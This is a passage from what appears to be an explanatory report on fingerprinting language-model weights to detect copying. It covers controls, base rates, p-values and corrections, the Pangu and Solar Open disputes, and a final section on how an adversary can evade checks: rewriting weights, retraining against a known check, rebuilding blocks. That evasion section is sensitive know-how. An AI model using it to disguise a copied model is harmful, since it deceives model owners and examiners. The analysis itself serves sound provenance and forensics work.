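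|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models Llama-like | 14 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| At least one is Gemma or Falcon | 13 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

An examiner who tested a Llama-like suspect and used only Gemma and Falcon as controls would find almost any score suspicious. (The paper's charts show scores normalised to run from 0 to 1, and the table's scores may be too. If so, the raw correlations would be lower, but the two groups would be even further apart.)

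Models from the same developer can score even higher. On AWM, the 27 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.0084, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored 0.084. Llama 3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1-8B, scored only about 0.04 against its parent. If Alibaba trained the two Qwen3 models from separate random weights, any AWM threshold low enough to identify the Llama pair as related would also wrongly flag the Qwen3 pair.

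The best controls share the suspect's architecture, size and, as far as possible, training data. The strictest control is a model trained in the same way from a different random seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) trained small Qwen-style models from four seeds for this purpose, and reports that several older methods make errors on them. Few large models have such a control, so the examiner usually has to use the most similar public models.

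### When true copies are rare

A threshold that works well for one suspect can fail badly in a search. Suppose someone scans the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face for copies of a known model, 1,000 copies exist, and the method catches all of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 29,000 innocent models, so only about 3% of its flags are right:

| False positive rate | Innocent models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
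|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28,990 | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 2,899 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 290 | 78% |
| 0.001% | 29 | 97% |

The examiner can apply the same calculation to a single suspect by using odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of a copy by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which here is 100% / 1%, or 100. In the scan, the odds rise from 1 to 2,899 to about 1 to 29. If a leaked email had already made copying as likely as not, a positive result would raise the odds from even to 100 to 1, a probability of 99%.

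An accuser can blur the two cases by finding a suspect through a scan, then presenting its score as if the model had already been under suspicion. The scan's result can count as evidence only once, so the odds before the scan that the model is a copy are the same as for a model picked at random.

The probabilities a scanner reports also depend on the starting odds. If the scanner's formula was fitted on equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, a probability of 0.90 means the evidence favours a relationship by 9 to 1. For a repository with starting odds of 1 to 2,899, the probability of a relationship is then only 0.3%.

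### What a clean test record shows

To keep most flags correct in such a scan, the examiner needs a false positive rate near 0.01%, and few benchmarks can demonstrate one. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs. If the true rate were f and the pairs were independent, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − f)¹⁰⁷

If the false-positive rate were about 2.8%, the chance of seeing no false flags in 107 unrelated pairs would be 5%. A clean result therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs approximates this limit, so AWM's 90 unrelated pairs allow a rate of up to 3.3%. A rate of 2.8% would mean about 80,000 false flags across Hugging Face, and a clean result on 107 pairs can't distinguish that from none.

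Bin Adil and Aamir's pairs also repeat about 15 combinations of model families. If a false match depends mainly on the two families involved, the true rate could be as high as 18%. Showing a rate below 0.001% would take about 300,000 independent pairs, far more than today's separately trained language models could supply without heavy repetition. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* lists accidental matches in large registers among the problems that still need study.

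### Exact p-values and repeated comparisons

The exact tests of Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit because their false positive rate follows from a mathematical argument, so the examiner can choose any rate in advance without collecting unrelated models for comparison. If the known model's training treated all hidden units alike and the suspect model is independent of the known one, the chance of a p-value of 0.001 or less is at most 1 in 1,000.

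The probability that the suspect model is not a copy also depends on the starting odds, as in the scan, so a p-value alone cannot give it. A low p-value doesn't prove copying either, because a shared seed could also produce one.

The more known models an examiner tries, the more likely an accidental match becomes. Comparing one unrelated model with the 37 base models in modelDNA's register, at a false positive rate of 1% each, gives a 31% chance of at least one false match if the errors are independent. With the roughly 150 base models in Cisco's register, the chance is 78%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. For 37 known models and an overall rate of 1%, each comparison needs a p-value of about 0.00027 or lower. A test that ranks the real model among shuffled copies would need 3,699 copies to reach that p-value,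 instead of the usual 99.

Comparing every pair of repositories on Hugging Face would take about 4.2 trillion tests. To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, an examiner would need a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each match. Zhu and colleagues' matching tests gave values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for related models, so they could meet this standard if nobody had shuffled the copy's weights.

The known models are easy to count, but an accuser may also have tried several metrics, layers, types of matrix and probe sets, and reported only the most striking result. Twenty independent measurements, each with a 5% false positive rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false match. Readers can't correct for this unless the accuser says how many measurements they tried.

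### The Pangu dispute

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted on GitHub the paper that introduced the standard deviation curves. In it, Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training a new model, and accused the company of fabricating parts of its technical report.

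The main evidence was an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves. By matrix, the correlation was 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs. Most other pairs of models in the paper scored between 0.3 and 0.7. According to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost, the post also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

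Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found it in a web archive and someone uploaded it again.

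The copyright notice is weak evidence that Huawei copied the model's weights. It shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which Huawei in effect acknowledged, but the code that runs a model doesn't contain its weights.

The correlation of 0.927 looks less exceptional with better controls. Nine of the 14 models that Yoon and colleagues list for their experiments are Alibaba's, and three of the others are Llama 3.1 models or derived from one, so their background of 0.3 to 0.7 comes from very few independent developers. In *Who Built This Model?*, five of the 27 unrelated pairs scored above 0.927, including Llama 3.1-8B with Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B with DeepSeek's first 7-billion-weight model. If that paper rescaled its scores from the range −1 to 1, the highest of the 27 would be 0.91 on the original scale, just below Pangu's. But Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B scored 0.984, or 0.968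 without the rescaling, though their AWM score of 0.012 gives no sign of shared weights. Similar designs and training recipes can evidently produce curves at least as close as Pangu's and Qwen's.

The AWM paper by Zeng and colleagues reports the same weakness. Lightly fine-tuned models have curves that match their parents' almost perfectly, yet their similarity was only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs. Comparing curves identified 80% of upcycled models at a false positive rate of 1%, so the method can be of some use in a case like Pangu, but its margin for error is small.

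Ordinary significance tests make the match look far stronger than it is. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, and the standard p-value for a correlation of 0.927 between two sets of 48 points is about 3 × 10⁻²¹. That formula treats the layers as independent, but neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, and the curves of unrelated models often rise or fall together. The lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 3, 5, 7 have a correlation of 0.95 because both rise.

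Yoon and colleagues also argue that the fingerprint must be durable because it survived the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reported for Pangu. This argument is circular, because the fingerprint could only have survived that training if Pangu descends from Qwen, which is what they set out to prove.

In an update preserved with the re-uploaded files, Yoon and colleagues add more comparisons. Pangu's normalisation gains and its query, key and value biases also vary from layer to layer much as Qwen2.5-14B's do. The biases are somewhat stronger evidence, because most open models no longer have them, although including biases is an architectural choice. Yoon and colleagues concede that one or two overlaps could be coincidences and that some models overlap in their value and output matrices. Pangu's correlations are highest in those two matrices. They argue that Pangu has too many overlaps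 for coincidence, but these comparisons all use the same statistic, so a shared design or training recipe could raise all the correlations at once. They also mention messages from people who said they worked on Pangu, but admit that nobody could verify those people's identities.

GhostSpec also gave Pangu and Qwen a high similarity score, which its designers treated only as a lead. The scores in this case justified a closer look but not the accusation of fabrication. Because Huawei published the weights, an examiner could check whether Pangu's coordinates and attention units match Qwen's. Such a match would be much harder to explain by a shared design than the high scores are.

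### The Solar Open dispute

Six months later, a similar accusation in South Korea failed once the accuser added controls. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a contest to develop independent foundation models, whose first round was due to eliminate one team that month, according to Digital Today.

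Ko's evidence was the cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation gains, which KoreaTechDesk reported as 96.8%. Gains are nearly all positive, so two unrelated lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Take the gains (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.0, 1.1, 0.9). Their cosine is 0.99, but after subtracting the average from each list, it is −0.5. For long unrelated lists whose standard deviation is a fraction c of their average,

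cos ≈ 1/(1 + c²)

so gains that vary by 23% around their average give a cosine of 0.95 with no relationship at all.

Ko's company reached the same conclusion in Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It compared the disputed pair with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and with Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE:

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine of the gains | After subtracting averages |
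|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A second control used only Solar and GLM. Layers with the same number in the two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.950, compared with 0.940 for layers with different numbers. In an ordinary fine-tune, each layer should resemble its own original far more than it resembles the other layers.

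Sionic AI withdrew its technical conclusion but did not declare Solar independent. The gains make up less than 0.0002% of the model's weights, and Sionic AI recommended tests such as HuRef and REEF for a fuller answer. Upstage had by then held a verification meeting in Seoul. It acknowledged that its software for running the model used open-source code from Hugging Face, and it corrected the licence notice. As with Pangu, the origin of the code was a separate question from the origin of the weights.

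### Abstaining and wording a finding

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA with the Pangu dispute in mind. They consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make, and accept more missed copies to avoid one. The scanner reports a match only if its probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it gives no verdict and labels the evidence "suggestive, not conclusive".

Bin Adil and Aamir replace missing measurements with the average for unrelated pairs, which supports the same aim. They also stop the formula from giving any measurement a negative weight, because with a negative weight, someone could make a copy look less related by raising its similarity on that measurement. Before each release, automatic tests on artificial models must produce no false positives among independent models of the same architecture.

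The abstention band has already been useful, although the modelDNA paper describes it as empty on real models. The highest-scoring unrelated pair in LineageBench had a probability of 0.66, so a threshold of 0.50 would have produced a false accusation. But the scanner labels this band "same family, unresolved", which would still be wrong for two unrelated models, so "inconclusive" would be a safer label.

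modelDNA also words a match cautiously, reporting that "weights are statistically consistent with derivation from X", and prints the scores of unrelated models beside each result. That wording leaves room for other explanations, such as a common ancestor. Thakur and Khoury point out that similarity alone doesn't certify that one model inherited another's weights. The scanner marks a publisher's account as inconsistent only if the publisher named a parent and the weights strongly contradict that claim, so an empty metadata field never counts as a false claim.

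Anyone can repeat a modelDNA result by using the same version of its register. Bin Adil and Aamir say no neutral party could rerun the numbers in the Pangu dispute while the press was covering the accusation.

### Checks that have to agree

A second method can make a finding much stronger. In the scan with 1,000 true copies, one positive result left odds of about 1 to 29 that the model was a copy. A positive result from a second method that also catches every copy and has its own 1% false positive rate would raise those odds to about 100 to 29, a probability of 78%. A third such result would raise the probability to 99.7%.

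This works only if the methods make their errors on different pairs, and they may not. Among the 27 unrelated pairs in *Who Built This Model?*, Llama 2-7B and DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model had the highest score on the standard deviation curves, at 0.956. They also had the highest HuRef score, at 0.38, while no other pair exceeded 0.09. AWM gave the same pair a score of 0.008. An examiner who counted the two high scores as independent signs of copying would have been misled.

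An examiner can reduce this risk by working through different kinds of evidence in a fixed order:

1. Write down the known model, the methods, their settings, the controls and the thresholds before looking at the suspect's scores. Record every comparison, including those that find nothing.
2. Compare file hashes, then sampled weights. For an ordinary fine-tune, a direct cosine far above that of similar unrelated models may nearly settle the matter.
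3. Match the hidden units or coordinates of the two models. If nobody has shuffled the suspect, this can give an exact p-value, which the examiner should correct for the number of known models tried. If someone has, use a test that tolerates reordering and check it against controls.
4. Look for evidence that would be hard to explain by a shared design. The matched layers should come in a sensible order, for example, and several separate blocks should each match on their own. A comparison of activations on a fixed probe set can add support if its threshold comes from suitable controls.
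5. Consider the innocent explanations, including a shared seed, a common ancestor and a licence that permits the use. Establish from dates or other records which model came first.
6. Give the suspect's developer the results and a chance to answer. Saved copies from early in training can be persuasive, because a model trained from scratch should resemble the known model no more at the start than at the end.

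Methods can agree even if some scores are low. A shuffled copy will have a direct cosine similarity near zero, but this isn't evidence against copying, because direct cosine similarity can't detect shuffled copies. A low score is evidence against copying only if the method would probably have detected a copy with the modifications in question. If a method that should have worked finds no match, the examiner should report the conflict and abstain.

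An examiner could report that Code Llama's weights are statistically consistent with derivation from Llama 2-7B. The report would include the direct cosine of 0.53 and the fact that none of Tang and colleagues' 588 unrelated pairs reached 0.5. It would also include the p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ from Zhu and colleagues' matching test, and the fact that this was one of 210 pairs they compared. Neither result shows which model came first, so the examiner would rely on Meta's release dates, July 2023 for Llama 2 and August 2023 for Code Llama.

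## What evasion costs a determined adversary

Most of the derived models in published tests came from developers who had no reason to disguise them. Bin Adil and Aamir expect the same is true of most models on Hugging Face. Undeclared copies can be just as easy to expose. In June 2024, for instance, outside investigators showed that the Llama3-V project was largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

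A determined adversary knows the published methods and will spend money, or accept a worse model, to beat them. Most of the evidence about such adversaries comes from designers who attacked their own methods. Their results may be too favourable, because Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) bypassed all ten fingerprinting schemes they attacked in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, with little loss of usefulness. Most of the ten schemes used embedded marks that are checked through a model's outputs.

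| What the adversary does | Computing needed | Loss of quality | Checks that should still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the weights without changing the outputs | minutes | none | robust matching test, most activation comparisons, all output tests |
| Retrains the copy against one check | hours to days on one graphics card | from unknown to severe | checks that the retraining did not target, and sometimes the same check with secret probes |
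| Rebuilds parts of the copy | hours | unknown | robust matching test, comparisons of the untouched parts |
| Trains a new model | tens of thousands of processor-hours for 7 billion weights | depends on the budget | no weight comparison; output tests may give hints |

### Rewriting the weights

Reordering a model's units takes almost no effort, but it defeats only one of the six methods that Tang and colleagues tested, the direct cosine. After the full shuffle, TrFP still scored 0.997 and AttnDiff at least 0.996.

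The broader rewrite that hid Llama 2-7B from HuRef and the exact tests, by rotating the residual stream and changing the normalisation gains, also works on fine-tunes. Zhu and colleagues applied it to two of them, then compared the results with the original Llama 2-7B:

| Model | HuRef's three products | Exact test, up matrices | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 0.99 to 1.00 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
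| Vicuna-7B v1.5, rewritten | 0.09 to 0.16 | 0.69 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Nous-Hermes-7B, rewritten | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.77 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| AmberChat (independent) | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The rewritten fine-tunes look no more closely related to Llama 2-7B than AmberChat does when compared using either HuRef's products or the exact test. The robust test, which matches hidden units by their activations, still recognised both fine-tunes. Users would notice no change, because the rewritten Vicuna's predictions differed from Llama 2's by exactly as much as the ordinary Vicuna's did.

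HuRef would probably recognise these copies if the gains were multiplied into the matrices first. AWM might still miss them, since Zeng and colleagues tested it on one rewrite at a time and never on a rotation of the whole stream.

### Retraining against a known check

An adversary can also fine-tune a copy to lower its score on one check. Tang and colleagues assumed that the adversary knows exactly how TrFP works but not which texts the owner will use as probes. They used LoRA to fine-tune Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 1,000 steps, penalising resemblance to the original on 200 items from TruthfulQA. The owner's secret probes were 200 texts from ToxiGen, a collection about toxic language.

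Similarity on the adversary's own probes quickly fell towards −1, the lowest possible score. Similarity on the owner's probes stayed above the 0.5 threshold throughout, for both models and at every penalty strength. Increasing the penalty soon stopped lowering that score but continued to damage the model. For Falcon3-7B, doubling the penalty's weight from 5 to 10 helped the adversary little and made the model substantially worse.

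A score near −1 would look suspicious because unrelated models averaged 0.248 in the 56-model comparison. Such a score means the copy responds to each probe in the opposite way to the original. A careful adversary could avoid this by stopping before the score gets that low.

The attack was fairly mild, since it used a short training run that changed the weights only through small adapters. The two probe sets also covered different subjects. The TrFP paper names ToxiGen as its usual source of probes, so a real adversary could train on other ToxiGen texts, and the evasion might then carry over better. Tang and colleagues say that stronger attacks still need study. They give no weight-based scores for the altered models, but after so little training, the direct cosine would probably still have identified them.

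Hu and colleagues varied how much the adversary knew about LLMPrint, whose prompts leave the known model almost undecided between two words. They took copies of Llama 3-8B that LLMPrint had already caught and fine-tuned them to escape:

| What the adversary knew | Copies still caught |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts and word pairs | 0% |
| The method, its settings and the instruction that opens every prompt | 16.7% |
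| Only the general idea | 96.7% |

An adversary needed the exact prompts to evade identification every time, but knowing the settings and the opening instruction was enough to evade it five times out of six. Hu and colleagues consider this more knowledge than a real adversary would have. Yet their paper prints the instruction, the settings and the 400 words they draw the pairs from, so an owner who used these defaults would give the adversary most of that knowledge.

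The adversary didn't need to guess the owner's word pairs. The published words form up to 3,800 pairs within their categories, so two random selections of 300 would share only about 24. The retraining evidently also worked on prompts the adversary had never seen, unlike the retraining against TrFP. LLMPrint's prompts all open with the same instruction and come from the same optimisation method, which may make them too similar for secrecy to help much.

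Building 300 prompts takes about 60 hours on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. An adversary who builds a practice set therefore needs a few days of computing, plus the fine-tuning. The loss in quality is unknown, because Hu and colleagues report only detection rates for these attacks.

Blocking LLMPrint's prompts takes less effort than retraining the model, but it worked poorly. A detector of malicious instructions let 95% of the prompts through, and a filter for improbable text let 81% through. Using only the prompts that passed, LLMPrint still identified at least 92% of Llama 3-8B's fine-tunes and 83% of its quantized copies.

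### Rebuilding parts of the model

Zhu and colleagues tested replacing a block's original weights with newly trained ones in Vicuna-7B. In each of 32 runs, they gave one feed-forward block random weights and trained it to imitate the original block. They then used the robust test to compare the new block with its counterpart in Llama 2-7B.

All 32 rebuilt blocks still matched. Thirty scored 10⁻³²³ or lower, while layer 32 scored about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ and layer 31 about 10⁻²⁶. Layer 31 was also the worst imitation, with nearly 200 times the error of the next worst, although this may be because its outputs are larger.

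The whole model would have been easy to recognise anyway, because the other 31 blocks were intact. The match on a block containing none of the original weights is more surprising. The robust test checks whether gate and up activations pair up the same way in both models, and the new hidden units probably recreated those pairings as they learned to reproduce the old block's outputs.

This makes the test harder to evade, but it also means a match doesn't always show copied weights. A block trained from random weights on another block's outputs is in effect distilled from that block. A whole model distilled from random weights normally learns only from its teacher's final answers or probabilities, so its blocks needn't resemble the teacher's. Such a model probably wouldn't match, but Zhu and colleagues don't report testing one.

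The amount of computing required wouldn't deter many adversaries. Each run used 10,000 steps with 5,000 random inputs per step. By a rough estimate, rebuilding all 32 blocks this way would take less than a ten-thousandth of the computing needed to train Llama 2-7B. Quality is a bigger problem, because small errors in 32 blocks could add up. Zhu and colleagues don't say how even one replacement affected the model's answers. Rebuilding every feed-forward block would also leave the embedding table and the query and key matrices unchanged, and those are all AWM needs.

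### Training a new model

Training from new random weights escapes every weight comparison, but it gives up most of the savings from copying. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token, or about 8.4 × 10²² for a model with 7 billion weights and Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens. At 400 trillion calculations a second, one data-centre graphics processor would need about 58,000 hours, costing roughly $120,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A model with 70 billion weights would cost ten times as much to train on the same amount of text. These estimates leave out data, salaries and failed runs.

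Training a copy until the traces disappear could take even more computing power. AWM still recognised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after further training on 2.75 times as many tokens as were used to train Llama 2. An adversary with that much computing power could have trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch.

A much cheaper option is to take a different model with a permissive licence and fine-tune it on the known model's answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model to make the R1-Distill models. Weight comparisons correctly trace such a model to the base that was fine-tuned, but show no link to the model that supplied the answers. The adversary pays only for the answers and the fine-tuning, but the new model can learn from the known model only what its answers can teach.

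### What favours the examiner

Secret probes help because an adversary can't tell whether the evasion has worked. Weight comparisons don't offer this protection when the known model's weights are public, because the adversary can run the comparison too. AWM is so quick that the adversary can test a disguised copy, change it and test it again until the score is low enough.

Probes don't stay secret for long, however, because the examiner has to send the prompts to a paid service to test it, and the operator can log them. LLMPrint's strange, constantly repeated prompts would be easy to spot. Once the operator has them, detection could fall to zero, as it did in Hu and colleagues' test. Owners should therefore prepare several sets and assume each is safe to use only once. A new set for LLMPrint takes another 60 hours on the same card, while a new set for TrFP only requires running the known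 model on 200 more texts.

Using several kinds of check makes evasion harder still, and Bin Adil and Aamir recommend combining independent measurements so that the effort of evading each one adds up. Rewriting the weights does not evade LLMPrint, because the outputs stay the same. Fine-tuning against LLMPrint leaves the hidden units in their original order, so the matching tests should still work. An adversary could do both with a few days' computing, which would probably defeat the exact tests as well as LLMPrint. The robust test would be harder to defeat because it tolerates both rewriting and ordinary fine-tuning.

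An incomplete disguise can also produce contradictory results. For example, modelDNA reports a mismatch between direct cosine and singular values as an anomaly. For merged models, the scanner estimates each parent's share from the large matrices and again from the gains and biases, then warns the examiner if the two estimates conflict. Contradictions can also have innocent causes, such as reordering during conversion to GGUF.

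### What the tests leave open

Algebra guarantees that HuRef's products survive reordering, and that guarantee still holds. But it didn't rule out every attack, even when none was known, and Zhu and colleagues later found a rewrite that defeated HuRef with almost no effort.

The robust test has no comparable guarantee. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every rewrite that preserves a model's outputs. Instead, they retrained blocks from scratch, reasoning that if disguised versions of a block exist, training should be as likely to produce one as to produce something close to the original. The 32 matches are encouraging, but they all come from one model, and the training didn't try to avoid detection. An adversary who trained new blocks to evade the test might do better.

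The TrFP result has similar limits. The method withstood 1,000 steps of LoRA training on two models by an adversary with different probes, but a longer attack, or one that changed all the weights, could defeat it.

Few tests combine several changes. The closest is the rewritten Vicuna, which had a light fine-tune followed by several rewrites. None of these experiments rebuilt many blocks and then rewrote the result, or retrained a pruned copy against two checks at once. Heavily pruned models may be the hardest to recognise after such treatment, since one of them, Llama 3.2-1B, was already AWM's weakest match even though Meta had not tried to disguise it. Each further change might also make a copy less useful, but these tests don't measure the combined loss of quality.
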